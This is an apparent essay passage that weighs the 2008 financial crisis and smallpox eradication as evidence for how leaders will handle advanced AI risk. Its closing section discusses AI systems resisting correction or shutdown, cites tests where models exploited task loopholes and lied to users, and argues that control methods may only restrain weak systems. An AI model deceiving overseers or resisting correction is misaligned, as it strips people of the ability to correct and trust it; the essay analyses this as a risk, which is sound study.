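A bill in the House would have stopped the CFTC from acting on these derivatives without the Treasury's approval. In *Testimony Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (1998), Born objected that this would prevent the agency from acting even in an emergency. Six days later Born made a similar objection to the Treasury's own draft. Congress temporarily barred new rules that October. Born left in 1999, and in 2000 Congress exempted most over-the-counter derivatives from regulation.

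MIRI's example of neglected tail risk is that Summers and others ignored Born's warnings about excessive leverage. This merges two stages of the dispute. Born's agency asked questions in its May release, and her July testimony focused on fraud, large losses and rules that no longer fitted the market. She stressed leverage after September 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed under enormous debts, telling Congress that unlimited borrowing through derivatives might seriously endanger the economy. "Ignored" is also too mild, because officials answered her and Congress then took away her agency's power to act.

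Born's opponents had one reasonable argument. She acknowledged that some contracts outside the CFTC's exemptions might be illegal, so a public inquiry could have encouraged losing parties to refuse payment. But Congress could have made existing contracts enforceable and still let the agency collect information. On the day he signed the statement against Born's release, Greenspan himself said that nobody would fully know how vulnerable the market's structure was until something tested it.

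Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), gave a different warning in August 2005 at a conference of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. He argued that modern pay encouraged fund managers to take tail risks. For example, a fund that gains 2 percent in most years but has a 4 percent chance each year of losing 60 percent loses about 0.5 percent a year on average (0.96 × 2 − 0.04 × 60 ≈ −0.5). Yet the chance of ten good years in a row is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66 percent, so about two in three managers would collect a decade of bonuses for a strategy that harms their investors. Rajan also feared that banks had kept some of the worst risks themselves, in which case they might stop lending to one another. Summers, who was in the audience, called the premise "largely misguided".

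Rajan described how a financial crisis could spread, though he did not predict that American mortgages would start one. But his warning had little influence at the IMF, his employer. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined why the IMF had given so few clear warnings from 2004 to 2007. It blamed groupthink, a belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis, and weak analysis of the links between banks and the rest of the economy. Some economists had also held back criticism of powerful member countries because they doubted their managers would support them.

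### Why the warnings failed

Elites may have failed because they didn't see the danger, because they saw it but were profiting from the boom, or because those who saw it had no authority to act. Better evidence would help with the first problem but not much with the second, which calls for different incentives, or the third, which calls for different powers.

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tests whether people in the mortgage business knew a crash was coming. It looks at what managers did with their own homes. A manager might knowingly sell bad mortgages for a bonus, but he had no such incentive to lose money on his own house. If he expected a crash, he should have sold property, or at least not bought more.

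The economists chose 400 mid-level managers from the guest list of a 2006 mortgage-securities conference in Las Vegas and traced their homes through public records. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts, who worked for similar firms but did not cover housebuilders, and 400 lawyers outside property law. From 2004 to 2006, the managers sold homes slightly less often than the analysts did. In 2005, the managers bought about 12 second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, the difference from the analysts is statistically significant, but the difference from the lawyers isn't. Over the decade, the managers' property investments did worse than those of either comparison group.

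Larger bonuses might explain some of the home buying. Managers' average income at the time of purchase rose 37 percent between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16 percent for analysts. But a manager who foresaw the crash should also have foreseen the end of his bonuses, and many managers sold their new homes during the bust. The study can't rule out that some protected themselves in other ways, such as betting against housing shares. It also provides little evidence about chief executives, or about what managers thought of subprime loans. Still, it makes it unlikely that the people handling these securities generally expected house prices to crash.

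Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, found similar optimism in the banks' own forecasts. In August 2005 analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated losses on subprime mortgages under five assumptions about house prices:

| House prices | Analysts' probability | Expected loss on the loans |
|---|---|---|
| Three forecasts of rising prices | 80% | 1 to 6% |
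| No growth | 15% | 11.1% |
| Falling 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

Prices fell further than in the worst case, and by 2012 the forecast loss on similar loans was about 22 percent. The analysts were roughly right about what would happen if prices fell, but they underestimated the chance of a fall. Their probabilities imply an average loss of only about 7 percent (0.80 × 6 + 0.15 × 11.1 + 0.05 × 17.1), even if the loss is 6 percent in every case where prices rise.

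They also had reasons to doubt the optimistic cases. American house prices had risen by less than 1 percent a year after inflation from 1890 to 2004, yet the two most optimistic cases had them rising by at least 8 percent a year before inflation. A 5 percent chance of disaster is also large for a firm that the disaster could destroy. Lehman still nearly doubled its property holdings in the two years to the end of 2007, when they came to more than four times its own capital. An AI company could make the same mistake if its researchers accurately described a catastrophe and gave it a 5 percent chance, and the company treated that figure as a reason to continue.

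Foote and colleagues reject the popular story that insiders knowingly cheated everyone else. Six of the ten firms with the largest losses by June 2008 owned subprime lenders, and Bear Stearns executives had put their own money into the funds that collapsed. The biggest winner, hedge fund manager John Paulson, made $15 billion although he had never traded mortgages before. Borrowers also were not mainly victims of deceptive loans whose payments suddenly rose. In 84 percent of foreclosures from 2007 to 2010, the payment was still the same as at the start of the loan when the borrower first missed one.

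This evidence is weaker for the people at the very top. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in 2010 that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman had together taken about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales since 2000. Their remaining shares lost nearly all their value, but the executives still came out far ahead. Incentives can also affect what people believe. Cheng and colleagues note that they can't distinguish innocent mistakes about house prices from mistakes that bonuses encouraged.

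The IMF's economists received no bonuses for selling mortgages, but they were about as complacent as the bankers. Senior officials at the Fed and the Treasury were complacent too. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that in the summer of 2007 Bernanke and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson publicly assured people that the trouble in subprime mortgages would not spread. After the Bear Stearns funds failed, the Fed thought them "relatively unique", although many other funds had made the same investments. Greed is a poor explanation for this optimism, though career pressure may have discouraged dissent at these institutions.

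Lack of authority explains fewer of the failures. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that regulators in many areas had plenty of power and chose not to use it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, could have made investment banks hold more capital. Born did lack authority, and some regulators in 2005 may have too. Calculated Risk's *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission report* (2011) includes a blogger's recollection that officials privately told him political appointees were blocking tighter lending standards. This anecdote deserves limited weight because its sources are anonymous and the blogger published it after the crash.

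Over-optimism therefore looks like the main cause. Pay made it worse, and some of the people who were less optimistic lacked the authority to make themselves heard. This weakens the view that elites will be careful with AI because their own lives are at stake. Before 2008, many people similarly thought that self-preservation would keep banks from taking risks that could destroy them. Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that he had found a flaw in that belief. Self-interest protects people only from dangers they recognize, and the mortgage managers did not recognize the danger even though they worked close to it.

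The other explanations apply to AI to different degrees. Pay should matter less among AI leaders who think a disaster would kill them too, and about as much as in banking among those who don't. Lack of authority could matter more, because someone at an AI company may see a danger clearly, as staff who speak out claim to, but have no power to stop the work.

### Sinick's verdict

Sinick concluded that the decisions before 2008 were a "small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers will deal successfully with AI risk. He argued that the crisis was large enough to matter even compared with AI, and that it hurt most businesses and workers, including many people in power, who still failed to recognise the problem, coordinate and prevent it. He also thought the causes of the failure might recur with AI. Important people had been overconfident and had neglected tail risk, and some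 dangers fell outside every agency's job, so each agency could leave them to another.

The home purchases and the Lehman forecast support his point about overconfidence, and neither was in the one book he read. His point about responsibility is only partly right. No agency properly oversaw lending outside ordinary banks, but the most important missing rule, on mortgage standards, was clearly the Fed's job. Some financial firms could also choose their regulator, which gave agencies a reason to be lenient. That is closer to agencies competing for firms than to bystanders waiting for one another to act. AI companies could create the same pressure by threatening to move abroad.

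A more forgiving reading of the over-optimism evidence is that the crash was hard to foresee. Foote and colleagues point out that economists disagreed during the boom about whether house prices were too high, and that nobody has a reliable theory of bubbles. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) argue that crises almost by definition surprise the authorities, who would otherwise have prevented them. Supervisors who followed up every possible danger would mostly chase false alarms. An analyst who studies only crises therefore sees regulators at their worst.

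A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* answers that other people's mistakes don't excuse the regulators. Ordinary families were betting several times their wealth on a market they had little chance of understanding. The commentary seems right as a judgement of the regulators' process. Bankers could at least say that competitors would take their business if they stopped lending, but the regulators' job was to protect the system even when everyone in it was optimistic.

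### The rescue, and whether AI would allow one

Sinick judged only the years before the crash. *The System Worked* (2014), by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, makes the best case for the other side, arguing that international economic institutions responded well once the crisis began. World trade and output initially fell about as fast as after 1929, but they recovered much sooner, and governments mostly avoided trade wars like those of the 1930s.

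Elites did rather well at the global coordination that the 2008 rescue needed. Six central banks cut interest rates together on 8 October 2008. The Fed lent dollars to fourteen foreign central banks, which passed them on to banks that nobody else would lend to. In April 2009 leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed to triple the IMF's lending resources to $750 billion. American unemployment peaked at 10 percent, compared with about 25 percent in the Depression. MIRI described the coordination problem as national, which is roughly true of preventing the crisis but not of the rescue.

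They also abandoned long-held beliefs quickly. A Republican administration that favoured free markets took over Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and most of AIG within about ten days. This supports part of the argument for hope, since elites can act fast and against their ideology once a danger is obvious.

The government rescued Bear Stearns in March, let Lehman fail in September and saved AIG the next day, and the Commission concluded that this inconsistency added to the panic. The House of Representatives rejected the main $700 billion rescue bill before passing an amended version four days later. Bernanke told the Commission that twelve of the thirteen most important American financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two. Europe's debt crisis followed, and Greece eventually lost about a quarter of its output. Still, if elites had handled the emergency as badly as they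 had handled prevention, the world would probably have had a second Depression.

The rescue worked under conditions that might not hold in an AI crisis. The failing banks lacked money, and central banks could create as much of it as the rescue required. Officials could also draw on past experience, since Bernanke had spent much of his academic career studying the Depression. The banks wanted help and accepted it. Although the panic moved quickly, governments had days or weeks to meet, argue and change their minds.

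Speed may be a problem even in finance. Danielsson and Uthemann expect that when AI systems trade for banks, a crisis that once took days or weeks will take minutes or hours, because the first to sell gets the best price. Officials who waited for a weekend meeting would act after the damage was done. Danielsson and Uthemann advise authorities to build their own AI systems, connect them to those of private firms, and rehearse their response in advance.

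A limited AI accident looks repairable. If a faulty system damaged a power grid, its owner could switch it off and engineers could restore the supply. The shock might also produce better rules, as the 2008 crisis did when it led Congress in 2010 to give regulators authority over most of the derivatives Born had asked about twelve years earlier. But if a system resisted being switched off, nobody would have a remedy comparable to the Fed's money, and some losses from AI could be irreversible. Drezner's argument is therefore reassuring about accidents that leave institutions working, but offers very little reassurance about the outcome that worried MIRI most.

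### The score sheet for 2008

MIRI could not say how much advance work prevention would have needed. The evidence on lending rules and bank capital suggests that the amount was modest, because regulators already understood these tools and had several years to use them. Regulators also had plenty of earlier experience, since a typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis in about one year out of 43, according to figures that Danielsson and Uthemann use.

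| Feature | The 2008 crisis | Easier or harder than AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the threat | Hard to predict | Similar |
| Earlier experience | Centuries of banking crises, though not with these securities | Much easier |
| Kind of coordination | Mainly national for prevention, global for the rescue | Easier |
| Work needed in advance | Lending rules and more bank capital, using known methods | Easier |
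| Personal incentives of elites | Mixed: savings and reputations at risk, but large bonuses from the boom | Harder |
| Stakes | A worldwide recession | Harder, since a smaller danger attracts less effort |
| Cost of giving the hazard up | Lower bank profits and fewer home loans | Probably easier |
| Substitutes | Ordinary mortgages with checked incomes; derivatives traded on exchanges | Much easier |
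| Number of producers | Thousands of lenders, but only a few dozen large banks | Harder for now; similar if others can copy AI systems |
| Visibility of harm | Risky loans were visible; the banks' exposure mostly wasn't until 2007 | Somewhat easier |
| Ease of verification | Examiners could inspect banks, but derivatives hid many debts | Easier |
| **How elites performed** | Badly at prevention, well in the emergency after a confused start | |
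| **Features that explain the result** | Overconfidence about house prices, which pay reinforced; in the rescue, money and experience | |

Weak incentives excuse less of this failure than they normally would, because the mortgage managers misjudged the market even with their own homes at stake. The crisis therefore seems to be more than a "small" challenge to optimism about prevention. The difficulty of predicting crashes is a better excuse, but regulators did not have to predict this one to prepare for it. Foote and colleagues recommend making the housing finance system strong enough to survive large price changes, whatever causes them. In 2005 that would have meant asking what banks would lose if house prices fell for several years, and Lehman's analysts had already worked out much of the answer.

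## Judging the eradication of smallpox

Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, so it is the hopeful side's most complete example of prevention. Its common form killed about a third of the people who caught it. *A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela, 2010) cites an estimate of 300 million deaths in the twentieth century, more than twice the toll of all that century's wars.

### From a rejected proposal to the last case

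Doctors had been able to prevent smallpox since 1796, when Edward Jenner showed that infection with the milder cowpox protects against it. By the 1950s vaccination had ended local transmission in rich countries, but travellers kept bringing the disease back. In 1953 Brock Chisholm, the first head of the World Health Organization (WHO), proposed a worldwide eradication programme with a budget of about $131,000 a year. Delegates from Britain, the United States, India and elsewhere called smallpox a regional or local problem. In 1955 the World Health Assembly, in which the WHO's member states vote, rejected smallpox eradication as unrealistic. That same year it decided to try to eradicate malaria, a far more expensive project that was much less likely to work.

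Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, revived the idea of eradicating smallpox in 1958. The Soviet Union had stopped transmission within its borders in 1936 but recorded 537 cases from 1950 to 1957 because people carried the virus in from Afghanistan and Iran. He argued that global eradication would take ten years and cost less than vaccinating forever.

The World Health Assembly agreed unanimously in 1959 to eradicate smallpox, then provided almost no money. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, smallpox received 0.2 percent of the WHO's regular budget from 1960 to 1966. One medical officer and a secretary ran the programme at headquarters, while the malaria programme had 28 professional staff there. A Soviet delegate complained in 1965 that the WHO favoured malaria over smallpox.

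American support was partly accidental. President Lyndon Johnson wanted an initiative to mark the United Nations' twentieth anniversary, and American doctors were already vaccinating children against measles in West Africa. Two officials of the US Public Health Service, Benjamin Blood and James Watt, suggested that he use World Health Day in April 1965 to commit the country to eradicating smallpox, but no announcement followed. They tried again a month later, and his staff issued the announcement.

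In 1966 the head of the WHO asked for a separate smallpox budget of $2.4 million. The United States would have to pay about $800,000 a year, and it believed it was already spending $20 million a year on smallpox vaccination at home. The American delegation still proposed only about $1.4 million, and the Soviet Union backed a French proposal for about $1 million. Both proposals failed, and the full amount passed with two votes more than it needed after 19 developing countries and four small European ones spoke in favor.

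Some of this story comes from people with a stake in how it is told. The chapter is from the WHO's official history, *Smallpox and its eradication* (Fenner and colleagues, 1988). Donald Henderson and Isao Arita, who ran the campaign, helped write it. Their complaints about unhelpful superiors deserve some caution, but the budgets and votes are on record.

The intensified programme began in January 1967, when 31 countries with more than a billion people still had smallpox. The standard plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of each population, but that could leave 200,000 people unprotected in a city of a million. Henderson and Arita had therefore added the task of finding every case and investigating how it had arisen. Early work in western and central Africa showed that smallpox spread more slowly than most experts had thought, and finding cases became the core of the campaign.

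Health workers searched for people with the rash, isolated them, and vaccinated everyone around them. This could stop an outbreak even where many others remained unprotected, because patients spread little virus before they were visibly ill, and vaccination within a few days of exposure usually still worked. Of the 21 countries in the African programme, 17 were free of smallpox within two years. In India, staff sometimes paid infected beggar families to stay in isolation.

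*The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* reports that Iran concealed smallpox outbreaks from 1970 to 1972, Iraq from 1971 to 1972, and Somalia in 1976. A pilgrim who had travelled through Iraq carried the virus to Yugoslavia in 1972, where 175 people fell ill and 35 died. Refugees took the virus back into Bangladesh after the 1971 war.

The last person to catch smallpox naturally, a hospital cook in Somalia, developed the rash on 26 October 1977. Countries would stop vaccinating only if they believed the disease had disappeared everywhere, so independent scientists visited 63 countries to check. Indonesia told an early team that it could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most later hosts gave the same permission. A global commission signed the certificate of eradication on 9 December 1979, and the World Health Assembly endorsed it in May 1980.

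### Deaths, costs and savings

MIRI wrote that smallpox killed about 2 million people a year by 1966. *Lessons and Benefits*, the closing chapter of the WHO history, estimates 1.5 to 2 million deaths among 10 to 15 million cases in 1967, so MIRI's figure is at the top of that range. Governments had reported just under 50,000 cases for 1964, so the delegates who voted on the budget in 1966 were working from official totals that were probably 200 to 300 times too low. The delegates knew these totals were unreliable.

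MIRI also wrote that the United States spent about $100 million on routine vaccination in 1968. The history gives $92.8 million, or $150.2 million including lost working time, border checks and the other costs of protection. The vaccine killed nine Americans that year.

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| International contributions to eradication, 1967–1979 | $98 million |
| Spending by countries with smallpox, 1967–1979 | About $200 million |
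| American protection against smallpox, 1968 | $150 million a year |
| Protection in all industrialised countries, 1967 | About $350 million a year |
| Losses in developing countries, 1967 | At least $1,000 million a year |

The figures in the last two rows are rough. Only the United States had studied its costs in detail, so the history's figure for other rich countries is based on an assumed 25 cents a person. The figure for developing countries is mostly an estimate of the earnings lost when people died, extrapolated from India.

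Even so, eradication saved far more than it cost. The whole programme cost about $298 million, which the industrialised countries together could have recovered in about ten months from savings of $350 million a year. The United States could have paid for the whole programme alone and recovered its money in two years. If it had expected only ten years of savings, or about $1.5 billion, doing so would have been worthwhile at any chance of success above 20 percent, ignoring interest.

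The United States gave $25 million, which it recovered in about two months at the 1968 rate of saving. The history cites an estimate of 26 days, which may reflect later prices.

### Why paying for other countries was in rich countries' interest

Eradication is a weakest-link problem, so a country gains little by leaving the work to others. If one country failed to eliminate smallpox while every other country succeeded, its own people would keep dying of the disease and the others would have to keep vaccinating.

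Some governments could not stop transmission without help, and others had more urgent uses for the money. Barrett (2003) used a model combining epidemiology, economics and game theory to show that coordination is not always enough for eradication, even when the benefits to the world exceed the costs. Strong international institutions are generally needed as well. The WHO could not compel anyone, so it relied on persuasion. When health officials failed to respond, its staff sometimes went directly to heads of state.

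*The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) puts the ratio of worldwide benefits to costs at more than 400 to 1. The history's figures give a similar ratio if the annual loss of $1,350 million would have continued forever and future savings are discounted at 3 percent a year. On those assumptions, the benefits are worth $45 billion, about 460 times the international contributions. Including the $200 million that the poorer countries spent lowers the ratio to about 150. The higher ratio is still defensible for comparing benefits with extra costs, since few of those countries had to spend much more than they already did on smallpox control.

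Rich countries did not pay readily, although Barrett's theory predicts that they should have with gains this large. In February 1976, when the only known smallpox was in Ethiopia, Henderson warned a colleague that the money for that country would run out in April or May. The WHO had also cut its smallpox allocation by 29 percent while appealing to others for donations. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* reports that staff had to make personal and often repeated appeals for every contribution. Sweden gave $15.7 million, about sixteen times as much per person as the United States.

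*Smallpox and Global Governance*, published in Global Policy, mentions free riding among donors as part of Barrett's explanation. A country willing to pay the whole bill may still wait to see whether another country pays first. The failure of malaria eradication probably did more harm, because it convinced donors that eradicating any disease was unrealistic. UNICEF, the UN children's fund, had paid heavily for the malaria campaign and refused to support another eradication campaign. The biologist René Dubos, a distinguished critic, predicted in 1965 that eradication programmes would end up as curiosities on library shelves.

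Elites had strong financial reasons to fund the programme but still nearly let it run out of money. This weakens the argument that leaders will deal with AI because it is in their interest. The episode is also relevant to MIRI's question about outside effort, because a few determined officials kept reviving a project that governments had approved and then neglected. If the intensified campaign had started in 1959 and gone equally well, it would have saved perhaps ten million lives. It might have gone less well, though, because the forked needle that made vaccination easy came later.

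### MIRI's six answers

MIRI compared smallpox with the six features and found it "only somewhat analogous" to AGI. MIRI's answers on timing and experience are hard to dispute. Smallpox was thousands of years old when the campaign began. Nobody had eradicated a human disease before, but many countries had eliminated smallpox within their borders.

MIRI wrote that people had done most of the preparation before the campaign was announced. This is true of the vaccine but not of much else. A 1967 survey found that much of the vaccine in use, including some from rich countries, failed international standards. Staff also had to develop the search methods as they went, and senior WHO officials had objected to including research in the plan because they thought enough was already known. Staff could learn during the campaign because they could restart a failed local effort. The smallpox campaign fits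 Christiano's hope that people can learn from easier problems, but we can't infer from it whether a failure with AI would also leave time for another attempt.

The feature concerns the personal incentives of policy-makers, but MIRI's answer cites what countries would save on vaccination. Policy-makers' personal incentives were weak, because a minister in Washington or Moscow could protect himself with a vaccination and had almost nothing to fear from smallpox in Ethiopia. This makes the eventual success somewhat more impressive. The stakes were very large in human terms, as MIRI said, but most of the deaths were in poor countries.

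MIRI accepted that eradication required difficult global coordination but said its other answers showed that this coordination was unlike the kind AI may need. Its list omits the most important difference, which is that nobody made money from smallpox and no country had to give up anything it valued to be rid of it. The virus also had no animal host in which to survive, and its rash made cases easy to find. According to the history, this combination of advantages is unique among human infections. By the test of direction, smallpox was mostly an easier problem than AI, so success at it is weak evidence that elites will handle AI well.

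### Cooperation between Cold War rivals

The study did not consider the political setting, which might make the case more relevant. Manela calls eradication arguably the most successful collaboration between the superpowers during the Cold War. It lasted through the Vietnam War and through civil wars in several countries where the teams worked. The Soviet Union gave more than 1,400 million doses of vaccine from 1958 to 1979, while the United States gave more than 190 million doses and the most money. The accounts list Soviet contributions from 1967 at only $8.8 million, but with vaccine priced well below what it cost to make. Production in rich countries cost $30 to $40 per thousand doses, and at that rate all the Soviet vaccine would be worth $42 million to $56 million.

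This is good evidence that rivals can work on a shared danger without first settling their other disputes. Rivalry even helped, because both governments wanted influence in poor countries. Manela argues that Johnson's administration was looking for ways to repair the damage the Vietnam War had done to America's image. A rival's success also did no harm, because an Indian village protected with Soviet vaccine was one less source of infection for Americans.

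But the cooperation required very little trust. Laboratories could test donated vaccine, anyone could count the cases, and neither country became militarily weaker by contributing. The sums were tiny compared with either country's military budget, yet both governments had argued for smaller ones in 1966. Health was also an unusually easy subject to cooperate on. The Soviet Union had worked with the League of Nations on epidemics in the 1920s, years before it joined the League.

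MIRI's verdict therefore seems right about the case as a whole but too dismissive of this part. Rival governments might share methods for testing AI systems, or help poorer countries secure theirs, for the same reasons they shared vaccine. An agreement to stop building more powerful systems would require each government to give up an advantage while relying on its rivals to do the same, which the vaccination campaign never required.

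### The virus in the laboratories

Governments did face that kind of agreement over what remained of the virus. In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case, a medical photographer named Janet Parker caught smallpox at the University of Birmingham in England. She worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus, but nobody has established with certainty how it reached her. She died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease from her and survived. Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, killed himself.

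The WHO had already decided not to make the Birmingham laboratory one of its permanent smallpox centres, partly because of safety concerns, and Bedson was trying to finish his research before it closed. In 1973, smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people. The people responsible knew the danger better than almost anyone and were exposed to it themselves, but as with the mortgage managers, this didn't ensure that they were cautious enough.

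The Soviet government did much worse by secretly expanding its germ weapons programme after it signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior official in that programme who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the military kept an annual stockpile of 20 tonnes of smallpox virus. He also wrote that the 1980 declaration of eradication made the virus more attractive as a weapon, because countries would stop vaccinating. Igor Domaradsky, another scientist in the programme, recalled that Zhdanov himself had chaired the council that guided its research in the 1970s.

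Historians have only Alibek's word for some details, including the 20 tonnes, but the programme's existence is not in doubt. In 1991 a scientist at Vector, a laboratory complex in Siberia, told British and American inspectors that the complex was working on smallpox, although the only authorised Soviet stock was in Moscow. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the country had broken the treaty.

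The Soviet government kept its promise to donate vaccine but broke its promise to give up germ weapons. Differences between the two agreements help explain why. The weapons treaty had no inspectors, and a vaccine laboratory looks much like a weapons laboratory. Soviet scientists' superiors also told them that the Americans were cheating too. Success against the disease made cheating more valuable, since a population that no longer vaccinates is easier to attack. A halt to AI development could create the same problem, because the more faithfully other countries stopped, the larger the lead a secret project could gain. Defectors first revealed the Soviet programme, so protecting people who report violations may matter as much as formal monitoring.

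The remaining stocks are a milder version of the problem. Dozens of laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, and since the mid-1980s only two have been authorised to hold the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Russia. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set June 1999 as the date for destroying the remaining stocks. It postponed the deadline to 2002, then dropped it, and later assemblies put off the decision again.

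People who want to keep the virus say that scientists need it to test drugs and better vaccines in case somebody has a hidden supply. They can point to tecovirimat, a smallpox drug that American regulators approved in 2018. Their opponents answer that scientists have already learned most of what they need, and that every year of storage risks another outbreak like the one in Birmingham. Both sides have a reasonable case, so the delay isn't simply due to timidity. Even if inspectors watched the two laboratories destroy their samples, they wouldn't know whether others existed. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom near Washington. A Canadian team reported in 2018 that it had built a related virus, horsepox, from DNA ordered by post, which suggests that someone could recreate smallpox even if every vial were destroyed.

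The same difficulty could arise with a dangerous AI system, because its owner could copy its file before destroying the original in front of inspectors. An agreement not to build the system would avoid this problem, as long as others could detect any attempt to build it.

### The score sheet for smallpox

| Feature | Smallpox eradication | Easier or harder than AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the threat | Present for thousands of years | Much easier |
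| Earlier experience | Long use of vaccination, and elimination in many countries | Much easier |
| Kind of coordination | Weakest link, but rich countries could pay to strengthen poor ones | Easier, unless one careful AI project can protect everyone |
| Work needed in advance | A vaccine existed; staff improved the methods during the campaign | Easier |
| Personal incentives of elites | Weak: leaders could be vaccinated, though their countries would save money | Harder |
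| Stakes | 1.5 to 2 million deaths a year, mostly in poor countries | Harder, since a smaller danger attracts less effort |
| Cost of giving the hazard up | About $298 million in all, and nobody profited from the disease | Much easier |
| Substitutes | None needed | Much easier |
| Number of producers | None, but 31 countries still had the disease in 1967 | Harder for now; easier if others can copy AI systems |
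| Visibility of harm | An unmistakable rash | Much easier |
| Ease of verification | Good for the disease, very poor for hidden laboratory stocks | Easier for the disease; similar for the stocks |
| **How elites performed** | Neglectful until 1966, then successful with barely enough money; badly on secret weapons | |
| **Features that explain the result** | A visible disease, a good vaccine and persistent officials; for the weapons, secrecy and a growing reward for cheating | |

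The ratings apply to the disease unless a row is marked otherwise. The eradication campaign succeeded, while the weapons programme broke a treaty, so the verdict depends on which one an analyst scores. The better choice for a forecast about AI depends on whether safety will mainly require countries to contribute something or to refrain from something.

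## What sets advanced AI apart from every past case

AI differs from CFCs, bad mortgages and smallpox in dozens of ways, most of which matter for only one of the three. A few differences set AI apart from almost every past case, so they affect the forecast even if we have judged each case correctly.

### Differences that make AI harder

Regulators could make refrigerators and mortgages safer and still leave people with most of what they wanted. Refrigerators could run without ozone-depleting coolants, and many families could have bought a house with a safer loan. With advanced AI, customers pay for the ability to plan and act for long periods without help, and the same ability would let a system do great damage. Cheap substitutes explain much of the success with ozone, so the lack of them makes AI much harder to regulate.

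The danger of advanced AI can perhaps be separated from its value. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* points out that "goal-directedness" is a vague concept. Economic pressure may favour systems that pursue goals in some sense without favouring a drive to control everything. For example, a system might run a firm's accounts for a month without having any goal for what happens afterwards. If so, the dangerous kind of goal-seeking is incidental, like the chlorine in CFCs, but somebody still has to work out how to build useful systems without it.

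AI also promises military and commercial power to whoever leads. Among the cases judged so far, only the Soviet smallpox weapons program offered anything similar, and it also involved the worst behavior by a government. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By contrast, the United States stood to gain from restricting CFCs even if it acted alone.

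Scher and colleagues answer that the advantage is an illusion, because everyone loses a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all mental work). But a government that believes this may still not stop. Suppose two governments both think such a system has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it. A government that is certain its rival will go ahead gains almost no safety by stopping, and it gives up the benefits in the other 90 percent of outcomes. Their shared fear helps only if each can check that the other has stopped, because then both could stop and avoid the whole 10 percent.

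Experts also disagree about whether the danger is real. They disagreed about ozone and house prices too, but scientists could settle the ozone dispute by measuring the air. The AI dispute is largely about systems that nobody has built. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. An official can therefore find well-qualified support for either view. Scher and colleagues argue that a one-in-ten risk is intolerable, since governments regulate nuclear plants strictly over risks hundreds of times less likely. This should persuade anyone who accepts the figure, but nobody can base it on anything comparable to the tested parts and past faults that engineers use for much of a nuclear estimate.

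AI capability is also growing faster than governments usually make laws. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. The European Union took over three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. In three years, task length would grow nearly fiftyfold at the slower rate and about five-thousandfold at the faster one. However, METR tests mostly software work and considers figures above 16 hours unreliable.

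One reply is that what AI can do in a laboratory matters less than its use in the world. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people will be so concerned about safety that they may take decades to adopt advanced AI where mistakes could do serious harm. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* counters that even if hospitals and courts are slow, the developer will use the system from the first day, so slow adoption gives little protection against a danger that begins inside the company. Legislators can also write a law that experts may tighten without starting again, as the ozone negotiators did, but this would remove only part of the delay, and only after the first law exists.

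### Control methods that stop working

Advanced AI differs from past regulated hazards because the system itself could resist control. Companies and officials have often resisted regulation, but a hazard such as CFCs behaves the same whether or not scientists are measuring it. An AI system that can plan, and whose aims differ from its developers', would have a reason to avoid correction, because a corrected system would no longer pursue those aims.

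Scher and colleagues cite tests in which models exploited loopholes in their tasks and lied to users, although developers had tried to prevent both. These results show that training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers intend. They are weaker evidence that a future system would resist being changed, and AI Impacts' point about goals applies here too. But if a system did resist, regulators would have to worry that the hazard they were measuring might deceive them, which they did not have to do in any earlier case.

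It would also make success misleading, as Wei Dai feared in 2013. Suppose developers successfully use one method on ten systems, each stronger than the last. The method may give the systems the right aims, or it may only restrain systems too weak to get around it. Both explanations predict ten successes, so the likelihood ratio (the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other) is 1. Someone who started at 50 percent for each explanation should still be at 50 percent.

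People who only count successes will be much more confident. Under a standard rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of another success after *n* in a row is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 11/12, or about 92 percent, after ten successes. Mortgage lenders reasoned in much the same way while house prices were rising.

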